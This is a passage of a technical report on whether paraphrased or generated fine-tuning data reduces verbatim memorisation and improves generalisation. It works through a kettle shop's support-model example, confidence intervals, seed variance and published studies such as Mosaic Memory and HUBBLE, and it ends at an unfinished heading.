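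Training on paraphrases gives a model an advantage on reworded prompts, especially if the same larger model writes both the paraphrases and the test prompts from the same instructions. *ConStat* (2024), a method for detecting whether models have trained on test questions, uses different instructions for its training and test paraphrases. It also tests at both distances, with a reworded version of each benchmark and a set of new questions in the same style. The shop could go further and have employees write the test prompts.

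A model that improves on new examples from the same source may not improve on a different benchmark. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves, but stayed at about 28% on TrueDetective, a related benchmark. Random guessing scores about 24% there, so the questions may have been too hard to reveal a modest improvement. The second benchmark should be one on which the model already scores clearly above chance before fine-tuning.

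### Is a fall from 60 to 30 more than chance?

The two rates are 12% and 6%, a difference of 6 percentage points. Miller (2024) sets out the standard calculation in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Treating the two sets of results as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{500} + \frac{0.06 \times 0.94}{500}} = 0.018$$

The 95% confidence interval is 6 ± 1.96 × 1.8 points, or roughly 2.5 to 9.5 points. Zero is outside the interval, so chance variation in which examples the shop tested is unlikely to explain the difference, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

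Both models face the same 500 examples, so a paired analysis usually gives a narrower interval. Suppose both recite 20 of the responses, only the first model recites another 40, and only the second recites another 10. Then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{(40 + 10)/500 - 0.06^2}{500}} \approx 0.014$$

which gives an interval of about 3.3 to 8.7 points.

The five versions of an example are likely to behave alike, so the 2,500 prompts do not provide 2,500 independent observations. If the versions behaved identically, treating them as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Miller's correction for related questions made the standard error about three times larger on one reading-comprehension benchmark. Another solution is to recalculate the result on many random resamples of the data, keeping all versions of each question together, as in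 *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

### Why one run of each kind is not enough

The interval of 2.5 to 9.5 points is for the difference between these two trained models. It doesn't show how much that difference would change if the shop trained both again. A new random seed changes the order of the examples and, with LoRA, the starting values of the added matrices. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that performance varied substantially between seeds, especially on small datasets. Even models with similar overall accuracy can disagree on individual test examples, according to *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025).

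Suppose the shop trains each kind of model with five seeds and finds falls of 6, 2, 9, −1 and 5 points. The average fall is 4.2 points, with a 95% interval across seeds from −0.6 to 9.0. The first pair of models gave a convincing result on its own, but the five pairs together don't rule out that paraphrasing had no effect.

*A Shared Learning Rate Is Not a Neutral Control* (Zhu, 2026), a study of training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to imitate a larger one, gives two examples of why the number of seeds matters. With one seed, the ranking of two methods appeared to reverse when each used its best learning rate, but the reversal disappeared with three seeds. Another effect was about 3.6 points with three to five seeds per setting, but it could not be distinguished from zero (p = 0.25). With 12 seeds, the effect was 3.8 points and the evidence was stronger (p = 0.035).

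No single number of seeds suits every test. Slack and Al Moubayed used ten runs and drew different prefixes and suffixes for each. The shop should also generate new paraphrases for at least some of its runs, since one batch may happen to be unusually close to the originals.

### Other ways to get a misleading result

Paraphrases of test examples can easily leak into the training set if the shop paraphrases everything before splitting the data. If it holds out a random fifth of all the versions, each held-out version has about a 99.8% chance that at least one of the other four versions of the same example is in the training set. The shop should set aside whole examples before generating any paraphrases, and keep them away from the model that writes the paraphrases.

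Public benchmarks are harder to protect, because the larger model may have been trained on them. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) found test questions in CodeAlpaca, a training set written by a GPT model. Searching for matching text misses most reworded copies. Spiesberger and colleagues identified equivalent pairs by comparing embeddings and then having a language model judge the closest matches. No single published filtering method they tried removed more than 6.5% of those pairs. The shop has only a few hundred test prompts, so a person can read the closest matches.

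Synthetic text can also carry knowledge from the model that wrote it. If the larger model adds "Please unplug the kettle first" to its paraphrases, the tuned model may give better advice because of the new content, not the varied wording. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B for 32 epochs on mathematical solutions written by either a small or a larger Qwen3 model. Going from 200 to 800 examples reduced the share of test problems solved in at least one of several attempts from 54.0% to 49.5% when the small model wrote the solutions, but increased it from 51.0% to 63.0% when the larger one did.

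To check for this, the shop can have the larger model rewrite each original once and train on that version for five epochs. It can compare the result with one epoch on five different rewrites of each original by the same model. Both runs have 2,500 updates and the same teacher, but only the second has varied wording. The runs still differ in how often each response appears, so this control addresses the teacher's influence but not the effect of repetition.

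The outcome of the test can depend on the learning rate if the shop tunes it on the originals and reuses it for the enlarged set. Zhu compared learning from every token with learning from a selected 5% of them, and the gap in accuracy was 10.1 points at a learning rate of 0.0001 but 5.1 points at 0.00005. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) surveyed 64 papers on LoRA methods and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. In *Learning Rate Matters*, they compared standard LoRA with nine versions meant to improve on it, and the best results were within 1% to 2% of each other once they had tuned the rate for each. Tuning does not always reduce a difference this much. In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026), tuning reduced one new method's lead on a housing-law test, scored from 0 to 1, only from 0.108 to 0.090.

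A further problem for memorisation is that a low enough learning rate reduces recitation simply by preventing the model from learning. The shop should choose each rate by task performance on a validation set kept separate from the final test. It should then report recitation and task performance at every rate it tried, following Zhu's recommendation to publish results for all combinations of method and rate. Trying three rates with one seed for each of the five kinds of run takes 15 training runs, and four more seeds at the chosen rates take another 20.

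## Whether reworded or synthetic text reduces memorisation

Rewording reduces memorisation of a response when the reworded versions replace repeated training on the original. If they are added without reducing those repetitions, they probably increase memorisation, because each version reinforces the words it shares with the original. The evidence is indirect, since most of it comes from small models trained on books or web pages rather than on prompts and responses, and most of the tests measured whether a model recognised a text, not whether it reproduced it.

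### Copies with a few words changed

The most useful measurements began as research on copyright. A writer can check whether a company trained a model on their books by hiding an artificial passage in the text and later testing whether the model has memorised it. The passage has to appear many times to be detectable, but developers routinely delete exact repeats from training data. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, tested whether slightly different copies would work as well as exact ones.

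They had Llama 2 7B write 100 passages of 100 tokens each, and inserted every passage ten times into one of 100 public-domain books. They then trained CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the books for one epoch. In some runs the ten copies were identical, while in others one copy was the original and the other nine each had some tokens replaced. They tested membership inference on the original passage, measuring AUC against 100 passages the model had never seen.

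Ten exact copies gave an AUC of 0.90 and a single copy gave 0.59. The altered copies fell in between:

| Tokens replaced in each altered copy | AUC, random positions | Longest run shared by two copies | AUC, evenly spaced positions | Longest run shared by two copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.87 | 61 tokens | 0.86 | 41 tokens |
| 8 | 0.84 | 42 tokens | 0.83 | 22 tokens |
| 16 | 0.78 | 26 tokens | 0.75 | 11 tokens |
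| 32 | 0.68 | 14 tokens | 0.65 | 6 tokens |

When 32 tokens were replaced at even intervals, copies of a passage shared no more than about six consecutive tokens on average, but the passages were still easier to detect than those that appeared once. Repetition can therefore make a passage easier to detect even when the copies share no long runs of tokens. With eight replacements, spacing them evenly halved the longest shared run but hardly changed the AUC. Checking augmented data only for long exact matches would miss most of the copies that make a passage easier to detect.

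The model also seems to have memorised the altered copies about as well as the original. When Shilov and colleagues averaged the detection scores of all ten versions, the AUC at eight replacements was 0.83, compared with 0.84 for the original alone.

### How much is an altered copy worth?

An AUC is hard to interpret by itself, because it depends on the model, the learning rate and the passage. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, converted it into a number of exact copies. They trained models with one to ten exact copies of each passage and recorded the AUC for each number. If one original and nine altered copies are as detectable as ν exact copies, each altered copy is worth

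$$\rho = \frac{\nu - 1}{10 - 1}$$

of an exact one. In one run with ten tokens replaced, ν was 6.36, so ρ was 5.36/9, or about 0.60.

Averaged over five runs with GPT-Neo 1.3B, a copy with five tokens replaced contributed about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. If these contributions are additive, one original and nine such copies have the same effect as 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2 exact copies. The value fell to 0.65 with ten tokens replaced and 0.19 with 50. Results were similar for Gemma 2B, Phi-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Changing the learning rate changed how much the model memorised overall but had little effect on these values.

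Reordering a text reduces memorisation more than inserting a few random tokens. A copy with one random token inserted after every 20 contributed 0.83 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. Shuffling short fragments so that a tenth of all token pairs swapped order reduced this to 0.53.

Suppose the kettle shop augments its lid reply by replacing "photo" with "picture" and "post" with "mail". That changes two of about 24 tokens, or 8%. If the figures for 100-token passages carry over to such a short text, the new reply adds roughly 0.7 times as much to memorisation of the old one as another exact copy would. Substituting a few tokens in this way makes the dataset look varied, but the model still trains on nearly the same reply.

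### Full paraphrases

Shilov and colleagues also asked three language models to rephrase each passage in nine ways, "as if you are replacing the sentence entirely". The table compares the results for GPT-Neo 1.3B with those for random word replacement.

| Altered copy | Four-token sequences kept from the original | Worth in exact copies |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens replaced at random | 80% | 0.73 |
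| 10 tokens replaced at random | 65% | 0.54 |
| 20 tokens replaced at random | 42% | 0.34 |
| 25 tokens replaced at random | 33% | 0.29 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 29% | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 16% | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 8% | 0.13 |

(The first row is lower than the 0.8 given above because those replacements were words that fitted the context, and these are random.)

One original and nine paraphrases lead to as much memorisation as 2.2 to 4.1 exact copies, compared with 8.2 for the lightly edited versions. A paraphrase that keeps the whole meaning adds less than a copy whose meaning is spoiled by 15 random words, which has 0.43 times the effect of an exact copy. Shilov and colleagues conclude that this kind of memorisation depends mainly on shared tokens rather than shared meaning. This is consistent with what Liu, Liu and colleagues found for near-duplicates and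 paraphrases of news articles.

Overlap doesn't fully explain these values, though. GPT-4o's paraphrases kept slightly fewer four-token sequences than the passages with 25 random replacements, but had a slightly higher value. Coherence may explain the difference, since with ten replacements, choosing words that fitted the context raised the value from 0.54 to 0.65. The GPT-4o paraphrases also varied a lot in how many sequences they kept, so a few near-copies could have raised the average.

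In the university news item *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, Ntumba (2026) reports that "partially modified or reworded" text can contribute nearly as much to memorisation as exact copies, but does not clearly distinguish editing from paraphrasing. The paper supports the claim for text with a few changed words, but its paraphrases contributed at most a third as much.

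All three rewriting models had the same instructions, but the amount of original wording they kept differed by a factor of almost four, so asking for a paraphrase doesn't guarantee one. The shop should measure n-gram overlap between each rewording and its original before training, and send back any that are too close.

### Replacing repetition, or adding to it

These values give a rough forecast for the five kinds of training run described in *How to set up a fair test of augmentation*, where the shop has 500 originals and four rewordings of each. For each run, the table shows the equivalent number of exact copies of an original response.

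| Training data | Calculation | Distant paraphrases (ρ = 0.13) | Close paraphrases (ρ = 0.34) | Light edits (ρ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals, 5 epochs | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Enlarged set, 5 epochs | 5 + 20ρ | 7.6 | 11.8 | 21 |
| Enlarged set, 1 epoch | 1 + 4ρ | 1.5 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| Originals, 1 epoch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rewordings only, 1 epoch | 4ρ | 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

For the same number of updates, paraphrases cut memorisation from the equivalent of 5 epochs on the originals to the equivalent of between 1.5 and 2.4. One epoch on the originals alone gives 1, so the whole reduction comes from training on each original less often, and the paraphrases add some memorisation of their own. They do allow more training for a given amount of memorisation. The section *Whether varied examples improve generalisation more than repetition does* covers whether the model learns more from that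 training than from repetition.

If the shop enlarges the dataset but keeps the number of epochs the same, the equivalent rises. Light edits are hardly worth making in either case.

The order of the rows in this forecast is more trustworthy than the numbers, which depend on several assumptions that nobody has checked for fine-tuned responses. The forecast treats contributions as additive, but ρ is an average over nine variants, and the first might contribute more than the ninth. Shilov and colleagues trained for a single epoch and always included the original once, so the last row goes beyond anything they measured. They also trained on the whole text, without a prompt to identify which passage should come next.

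Small contributions can still add up, which may be why the models trained by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues could write out a text after seeing only half-corrupted copies of it. If each such copy counts as 0.19 of an exact one, 2,000 of them would equal about 380 exact copies. The shop's four rewordings per response fall far short of that, but a template that recurs with small changes in hundreds of support replies might come close.

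### From recognising a text to reciting it

Shilov and colleagues also tested whether the model would reproduce a passage, which membership inference can't show. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each original passage, decoded greedily, and compared the continuation with the true one using BLEU, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Copies in the training data | GPT-Neo 1.3B | GPT-Neo 2.7B |
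|---|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.175 | 0.308 |
| One original, nine with 5 tokens replaced | 0.134 | 0.237 |
| One original, nine with 10 tokens replaced | 0.108 | 0.170 |
| One original, nine with 20 tokens replaced | 0.096 | 0.111 |
| One original, nine with 50 tokens replaced | 0.062 | 0.073 |
| One original only | 0.062 | 0.059 |

When ten tokens were replaced, the altered copies produced 41% of the increase in BLEU that exact copies did in the smaller model, and 45% in the larger one. When 50 were replaced, they produced almost no increase, although membership inference could still detect them. Altering the copies may therefore reduce recitation faster than it reduces detection. The scores varied widely between passages. The percentages are also not directly comparable with ρ, because BLEU does not necessarily rise in proportion to the number of copies.

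Word-for-word recitation was rare. After training on ten exact copies of each passage, one model completed four of the 100 passages perfectly and the other completed five. The test covered replaced tokens but not paraphrases, so the effect of paraphrasing on recitation has to be inferred from its effect on detection.

A model trained on paraphrases may recite the original less often but recite a paraphrase instead, so it may still recite as much training text. If one prompt has five different replies in the training data, a model that fits them as well as possible gives each a probability of 0.2, and every sampled answer is still a training response. The shop therefore has to count matches with all five versions.

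### Hiding the wording and hiding the content

A good paraphrase keeps the facts, which is what the shop needs if it wants its model to stop repeating the lid reply word for word but still give the 14-day limit correctly. Keeping the facts is a problem when a reply contains a customer's address, because the address will be the same in every version.

The clearest evidence comes from pretraining. In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, with extra texts inserted up to 256 times. These included biographies of invented people and questions with answers from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. For a second pair of models, they replaced the repeated biographies and questions with rewordings by GPT-4.1 mini, so a text due to appear 64 times appeared in 64 different wordings. A program checked that each reworded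 biography still contained every personal detail.

The results for MMLU questions and biographies look contradictory. Models trained on reworded MMLU questions did no better than chance on the originals, but models trained on reworded biographies could still identify most of the personal details. Given a biography with one detail missing and ten or more candidates to choose from, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on rewordings was right 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the model trained on exact copies.

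The checking program probably explains much of the difference. An email address can't be reworded, so 64 paraphrases of a biography contain 64 exact copies of the address, surrounded by different text. The MMLU questions contained no text that had to stay the same.

The MMLU result is limited evidence about memorisation for two reasons. The test measured whether the models chose the right answer, not whether they could recite the question. Also, Spiesberger and colleagues found that fine-tuning on rewritten questions can raise scores on the originals, though their model had probably learned how to do the task in general.

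Paraphrasing even made some details easier to obtain. Given only a person's name, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on rewordings identified their details more accurately than the one trained on exact copies, at least for biographies with many repeats. A model that always sees an email address after the same sentences may need those sentences to recall it. Varied wording ties the address to the name instead, much as varied biographies helped Allen-Zhu and Li's models answer questions about people.

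Model size affected the result. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on rewordings recovered none of the details when it had to write them itself instead of choosing them from a list. This may be the same gap between exposure and extraction that canary tests show.

Models can remember which wording of a sentence they were trained on. Wei and colleagues took pairs of sentences with the same meaning and inserted one sentence from each pair into the training data. After the inserted sentence had appeared as few as four times, the models gave it a higher probability than its paraphrase more often than chance. Spreading the training over many versions therefore weakens the memory of any one version while preserving the facts they share.

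Whether paraphrasing helps the shop depends on which part of a reply it wants the model to forget. Take "We've posted your new lid and it should arrive on Tuesday." Four paraphrases might change every other word, but they must all keep "Tuesday" to be accurate. The customer's prompt doesn't include the day, and the model now trains on it five times per epoch instead of once. Paraphrasing could therefore make the model more likely to memorise a private detail, even if the recitation rate for whole replies falls. The shop should count recovered details separately, and remove or replace any that must not leak before it generates paraphrases.

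### Does a more capable model see through the rewording?

The paraphrase values of 0.13 to 0.34 all come from GPT-Neo 1.3B, which is old and weak by current standards. A stronger model might treat two wordings of the same reply as nearly the same example.

Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, looked for this in the gradient, the direction in which training on a text would move the weights. If two texts x and x′ have gradients g(x) and g(x′), their similarity as training examples is

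$$\text{sim}(x, x') = \frac{g(x) \cdot g(x')}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(x')\rVert}$$

A value near 1 means that training on either text changes the model in almost the same way. They compared each of 1,000 educational web pages with altered versions of itself, including translations into Chinese, French and German, and with unrelated English pages.

In the smaller and weaker models, the gradient from a page was often no more similar to the gradient from its translation than to the gradient from an unrelated English page. The text's language affected the gradient more than its meaning did. In more capable models, the gradients from a page and its translation were increasingly similar. The same change occurred within a single model as it trained, and took fewer steps in larger models.

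Kazdan and colleagues use this similarity to estimate how many independent examples a dataset is really worth. Applied to 500 replies in five versions each, their reasoning gives approximately

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{2{,}500}{1 + 4s}$$

where s is the average similarity between two versions of one reply, beyond what all replies have in common. If s is 0, the versions act as 2,500 separate examples. At 0.25 they are worth 1,250, and at 1 they are worth 500, the same as repeating the originals.

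This suggests that paraphrasing gives a small model more protection, because a rewording with few shared words does little to reinforce the original. It also makes overlap more important, since a small model responds mostly to shared words. Shilov and colleagues found a hint of this: relative to exact copies, altered copies contributed slightly more to memorisation in the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo than in the 1.3- and 2.7-billion versions, although the smallest model memorised far less overall.

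The gradient results do not firmly support a conclusion about memorisation. Kazdan and colleagues tested translations and surface changes such as dropped words, but not paraphrases in the same language. The models they trained themselves had 34 to 344 million parameters and were too small to recognise texts with the same meaning, so they used exact repeats in place of such texts and measured loss. Those runs show that repetition hurts larger models more, but they do not show that a capable model recites a text after training on its paraphrases.

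It is also unclear where a current 8-billion-parameter model falls on this scale. Capability depends on training as well as size, and a recent small model may respond to meaning much more than GPT-Neo did. If so, the table of five runs underestimates how much adding paraphrases contributes to memorisation, and the shop would see recitation stay high after augmentation. The shop can find out only by comparing the runs on its own model.

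### Replacing real replies with generated ones

The shop could go further and leave its real replies out of the training data, and have a larger model write all the examples. Whether this reduces memorisation depends on which text the test looks for, the shop's real replies or the larger model's examples.

The tuned model can reveal only as much of the customers' real messages and the employees' real replies as the generated examples pass on, but that may still be a lot. Wei and colleagues trained their paraphrase models on GPT-4.1 mini's versions of the biographies, not the originals, and 89% of the details could still be picked out. Rewriting real records therefore does not anonymise them unless it also changes the private details.

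Examples invented from a general description, such as "a customer asks about a kettle with a dented base", carry less risk, because the larger model never sees a real record. The risk is higher if the shop fine-tunes the larger model on its real replies to make the invented ones sound right. Barbero and colleagues found that a model can reproduce its own training examples while appearing to write new ones. The smaller model would then memorise a real reply to a customer from a dataset that looks synthetic. Before training, the shop should search the generated examples for close matches to the real ones, and for names, addresses and order numbers.

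There is no reason to expect an improvement when the test measures memorisation of the generated text itself, because models readily memorise machine-written text. Llama 2 generated all the passages that CroissantLLM and GPT-Neo learned to recognise, and Gemini Ultra generated the programs that Gemini Nano-1 memorised. A support model that recites an invented reply to the wrong customer leaks nothing private but still gives that customer the wrong answer.

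Generated text may even be easier to memorise if it is repetitive. Kazdan and colleagues measured how close each document in a collection is in meaning to its nearest neighbour. In both real and synthetic web text, once the collection was large enough, documents became more similar to their nearest neighbours faster than expected. In a synthetic collection of 44 million documents, this began at about a tenth of the size at which it began in real text. The shop's dataset is far smaller, at a few thousand examples, but a larger model that answers the same instruction 2,000 times may well open hundreds of replies with the same apology. Repeated phrases were among the best predictors of memorisation in the chatbot conversations that Borkar and colleagues studied.

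Adding generated examples to the real ones can also reduce memorisation, by diluting the real ones. Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts the same number of times into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and the 8-billion-parameter model memorised less from the larger set on nearly every test. In separate runs, a 1-billion-parameter model that saw the inserted texts only in the first quarter of training no longer showed memorisation of them at the end, because later training on other text had overwritten them.

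Both results favour adding examples about new situations over adding more versions of old ones, because text about a new situation shares fewer words with any single reply. The size of the benefit is uncertain, since the inserted texts made up 0.08% of the smaller pretraining set, whereas the shop's 500 real replies would make up 20% of a fine-tuning set of 2,500. Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that other examples can sometimes strengthen memorisation in fine-tuning. To measure dilution, the shop would keep the number of times it trains on each real reply fixed, add generated examples on other subjects, and test separately for memorisation of the real replies, the private details in them and the generated text.

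## Whether varied examples improve generalisation more than repetition does

Varied examples help a model most when they change what the right answer is, or when they present the same facts in different contexts. Repetition helps most when the model has to learn a long, unfamiliar kind of response, such as pages of reasoning that must end in an answer. Studies that favour variety and studies that favour repetition often measure success differently, so they conflict less than they appear to. Most did not test whether the model reproduces its training responses verbatim.

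### Several responses to the same prompt

Fine-tuning datasets usually pair each prompt with one response, although many prompts have several good ones. Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, work out when it is worth paying for more. Suppose a dataset has N prompts with K responses each. The average loss on this dataset is an estimate of the model's average loss over all the prompts and responses it could meet. For a given model, the variance of that estimate is

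$$\text{Var} = \frac{V_x}{N} + \frac{V_{y\mid x}}{NK}$$

where V_x is the variance in average loss between prompts and V_y|x is the variance in loss between responses to the same prompt. Extra responses shrink only the second term. If the kettle shop has 500 prompts and none of them mentions a missing cable, writing 50 replies to each prompt will not fill the gap.

Prompts and responses also differ in cost. If each prompt costs C_p and each response costs C_r, the dataset costs N(C_p + KC_r). For a fixed budget, the variance is then proportional to

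$$\left(V_x + \frac{V_{y\mid x}}{K}\right)\left(C_p + K C_r\right)$$

and this is smallest when

$$K^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{V_{y\mid x}}{V_x} \cdot \frac{C_p}{C_r}}$$

Suppose the ratio of the two variances is 0.5, and a new customer message costs the shop 32 times as much as a generated reply. The best number of replies per message is √(0.5 × 32) = 4. With a budget that would pay for 3,600 replies, the shop could afford about 109 messages with one reply each, 100 with four, or 75 with 16. Four replies per message give a variance about 18% lower than one. Sixteen give the same variance as one, because paying for the extra replies leaves the shop with too few messages.

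The formula describes how well a dataset represents the task, not how well a model trained on it performs. Amin and colleagues therefore fine-tuned language models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA, on datasets with several responses to each prompt. Every run on a dataset had the same number of updates, so a model given fewer responses per prompt trained on each one more often, which lets the experiment compare varied responses directly with repeated ones.

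Their main measure was the average loss per token on held-out responses. The table shows the effect of using two randomly chosen responses per prompt instead of one.

| Dataset | V_y\|x / V_x | Loss, one response | Loss, two responses | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems (CodeContests) | 1.10 | 0.792 | 0.712 | 10.1% |
| Instructions (Gold) | 0.75 | 1.556 | 1.515 | 2.6% |
| Instructions (UltraFeedback) | 0.14 | 1.052 | 1.038 | 1.3% |
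| Dialogue (Nectar) | 0.12 | 0.909 | 0.893 | 1.8% |

The reduction was largest for the two datasets whose responses varied most, as the formula predicts. On Gold, all seven models tested, including small ones, had a lower loss when trained on 16 responses per prompt than when trained on one. For Llama 3.2 1B, the loss fell from 1.638 to 1.508.

It is much less clear that the models gave better answers. For the programming problems, the researchers also ran the code. The model solved 14% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts when trained on one response per prompt, 17% with two and 13% with four. There were only 100 test problems, so the largest difference is four problems. The success rate for a single attempt was 4.2% with one response and 4.1% with two. On Gold, a reward model's score for the best of 16 answers fell from 10.63 to 8.30 as the number of random training responses per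 prompt rose from one to 16. This may be partly because small, older models wrote the Gold responses, so a model that reproduces their full range also reproduces the weak ones.

Training on several responses therefore helps the model reproduce the range of replies people might write. The kettle shop sends each customer only one reply, so the range matters less to the shop than whether that reply is right.

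In the same paper, Amin and colleagues test reworded prompts on a benchmark of 1,000 tasks written by Claude Opus 4.7, with four versions of each prompt and four responses to each version. Training on one prompt and one response per task gave a loss of 1.691. Using four responses to a single prompt reduced the loss to 1.622, and using four versions of the prompt, each with a different response, reduced it to 1.616. When the responses to the four versions were nearly identical, the loss was 1.630. Amin and colleagues call this result substantially weaker, but the loss still fell by about four-fifths as much as it did with different responses. Rewording prompts may therefore be useful even when the responses barely change, though repeating the responses could make recitation more likely.

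### Prompts that change the right answer

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu and colleagues, 2025), models trained with supervised fine-tuning did well on familiar tasks but failed when the rules changed. The paper is a major source of the common belief that supervised fine-tuning leads models to memorise while reinforcement learning leads them to generalise. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the failure in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* and traced much of it to training prompts whose instructions never varied.

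One of the researchers' two tasks is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Every training prompt used the names "up", "down", "left" and "right" for the moves. The test prompts used new names, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, and defined each one. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both scored zero. When the researchers kept the new instructions but scored the answers by the old names, success rates rose to 93% and 90%. Both models could still solve the puzzles, but they ignored the part of the prompt that had never changed during training.

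Success with the changed instructions usually rose briefly early in training, then fell to nearly zero as training continued. A kettle model could fail in the same way if every training prompt began with "Returns window: 14 days". It could learn to write "14 days" without using that line, and keep writing it after the shop changed the line to 30 days.

To prevent this, Lin and colleagues replaced the names of the moves in each training example with four random words and explained them in the prompt, so the model had to use the instructions to answer correctly. For General Points, a game of making 24 from four playing cards, the original training data always counted jacks, queens and kings as 10, and the varied data gave them other values. The table shows success rates, with a range where there were several tests.

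| Task and model | Training prompts | Familiar instructions | Changed instructions | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, Qwen | Fixed | 98% | 0% | 19–64% |
| Sokoban, Qwen | Varied | 91% | 84–92% | 9–53% |
| Sokoban, Llama | Fixed | 92% | 0% | 8–53% |
| Sokoban, Llama | Varied | 91% | 85–91% | 12–47% |
| General Points, Qwen | Fixed | 61% | 23–25% | 0–2% |
| General Points, Qwen | Varied | 78% | 70–71% | 1–3% |
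| General Points, Llama | Fixed | 71% | 0% | 1–2% |
| General Points, Llama | Varied | 82% | 64–72% | 0–4% |

The figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers reported the checkpoint with the best average on these same tests, but that can't account for a rise from 0% to over 80%. Their explanation doesn't fully cover Qwen's mistakes on General Points. Its answers scored only 1% under the old card values, so it was not simply applying the old rule.

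Varied prompts helped little on harder problems, such as those with a larger Sokoban grid or a fifth card. Adding chain of thought, where the training responses set out the reasoning before the answer, did help. With both varied prompts and chain of thought, Qwen solved 40% to 74% of the harder Sokoban puzzles and 29% to 84% of the harder card problems. A Qwen3 8B model, already trained on each task by reinforcement learning, generated the reasoning, and the researchers kept only the correct solutions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from that model's training.

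These varied prompts differ from paraphrases because changing the names of the moves changes the correct response, whereas rewording "My kettle arrived with a cracked lid" does not. The experiment is evidence for training on different conditions, such as a 14-day returns window in some prompts and a 30-day window in others, with responses to match. It provides little evidence about whether swapping in synonyms would help.

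In a more recent reply, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also attribute the failures to the data. They studied reasoning in Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models and found that a careful mixture of data sources worked much better than solutions from a larger model alone. When they also gave supervised fine-tuning as large a budget of sampled solutions as reinforcement learning had, it generalised better than reinforcement learning did. Part of that result comes from the amount of data, not its variety.

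### Facts in varied documents

Varied examples have a strong advantage over repetition for teaching facts that the model can use in new contexts, as Allen-Zhu and Li showed for pretraining using biographies. Kirchenbauer and colleagues fine-tuned models on documents about invented events and showed that learning facts and memorising text can progress differently within a single run.

Only 5% of the examples in each batch concerned the invented events, and the rest were ordinary web text. At first, the loss fell on both the training documents and held-out documents about the same events, so what the models were learning carried over to new text. The held-out loss then began to rise, while the models went on to memorise the training documents. By the end, the strongest models could complete the last 50 tokens of those documents word for word. When the team raised the share of invented documents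 to 50% or 100%, the models appeared to memorise them verbatim without first improving on the held-out documents. The models therefore needed other text in the batches, as well as varied documents about the events, to generalise.

The documents came in five styles, including news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. Leaving out all the news articles or all the blog posts had little effect on how much the models improved on questions about the events. If the same holds for the kettle shop, it could teach its model the guarantee terms through a policy page, some support replies and an internal memo, without covering every format a customer might use.

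### When generated variety helps and when it fails

Paraphrasing the responses helped on one very small dataset. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA to turn soft prompts, which are learned vectors that steer a model towards a task, into written instructions. They had 539 training examples and added ten paraphrases of each target instruction. They then gave the trained model's instructions to a language model and compared its answers with the correct ones. The score on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, was 0.12 without paraphrases and 0.18 with them, a statistically significant difference.

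Extra training may explain some of this improvement. The paper lists five epochs, and if both models trained for all five, the one with paraphrases had about ten times as many updates. Kongsomjit and colleagues report that paraphrasing reduced overfitting, but they did not measure how often the model copied its training instructions.

Generated data can make a model worse. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, fine-tuned GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B on generated datasets of equal size but different diversity. For questions about stories, they started with newly generated questions and lowered the diversity by replacing some of them with paraphrases of others. Loss on real test questions generally rose as the share of paraphrases grew, so for a fixed number of examples, new questions were generally more useful than paraphrases.

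In a task about completing short stories, training on more topics again lowered the loss. But a model trained on real examples always did better than one trained on the same number of generated examples, even when the generated stories were more diverse. Those stories differed from the real ones in length and other respects, so the extra variety took the training data further from the test data. Replacing only 10% of the real examples with generated ones increased the loss.

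Zhu and colleagues tested adding generated examples to about 2,000 real ones for each task, which someone with little data would do more often than replace real examples. Adding generated questions reduced the loss for question answering, though the 1-billion-parameter model got worse when about 80% of its data was generated. That model also benefited more from less diverse generated questions. Adding generated stories gradually increased the loss for story completion. In further tests with different dataset sizes, the 124-million-parameter model did worse on question answering as diversity rose, perhaps because it already struggled with the long passages.

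The kettle shop's enlarged set of originals and rewordings is also 80% generated. It may still work, because the shop's task and data differ from the study's. The study also has two weaknesses. Every model trained for three epochs, so adding examples also added updates. The study also measured performance only by loss on real text, which rises if a model's correct answers differ in style from the reference answers.

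### The case for repetition

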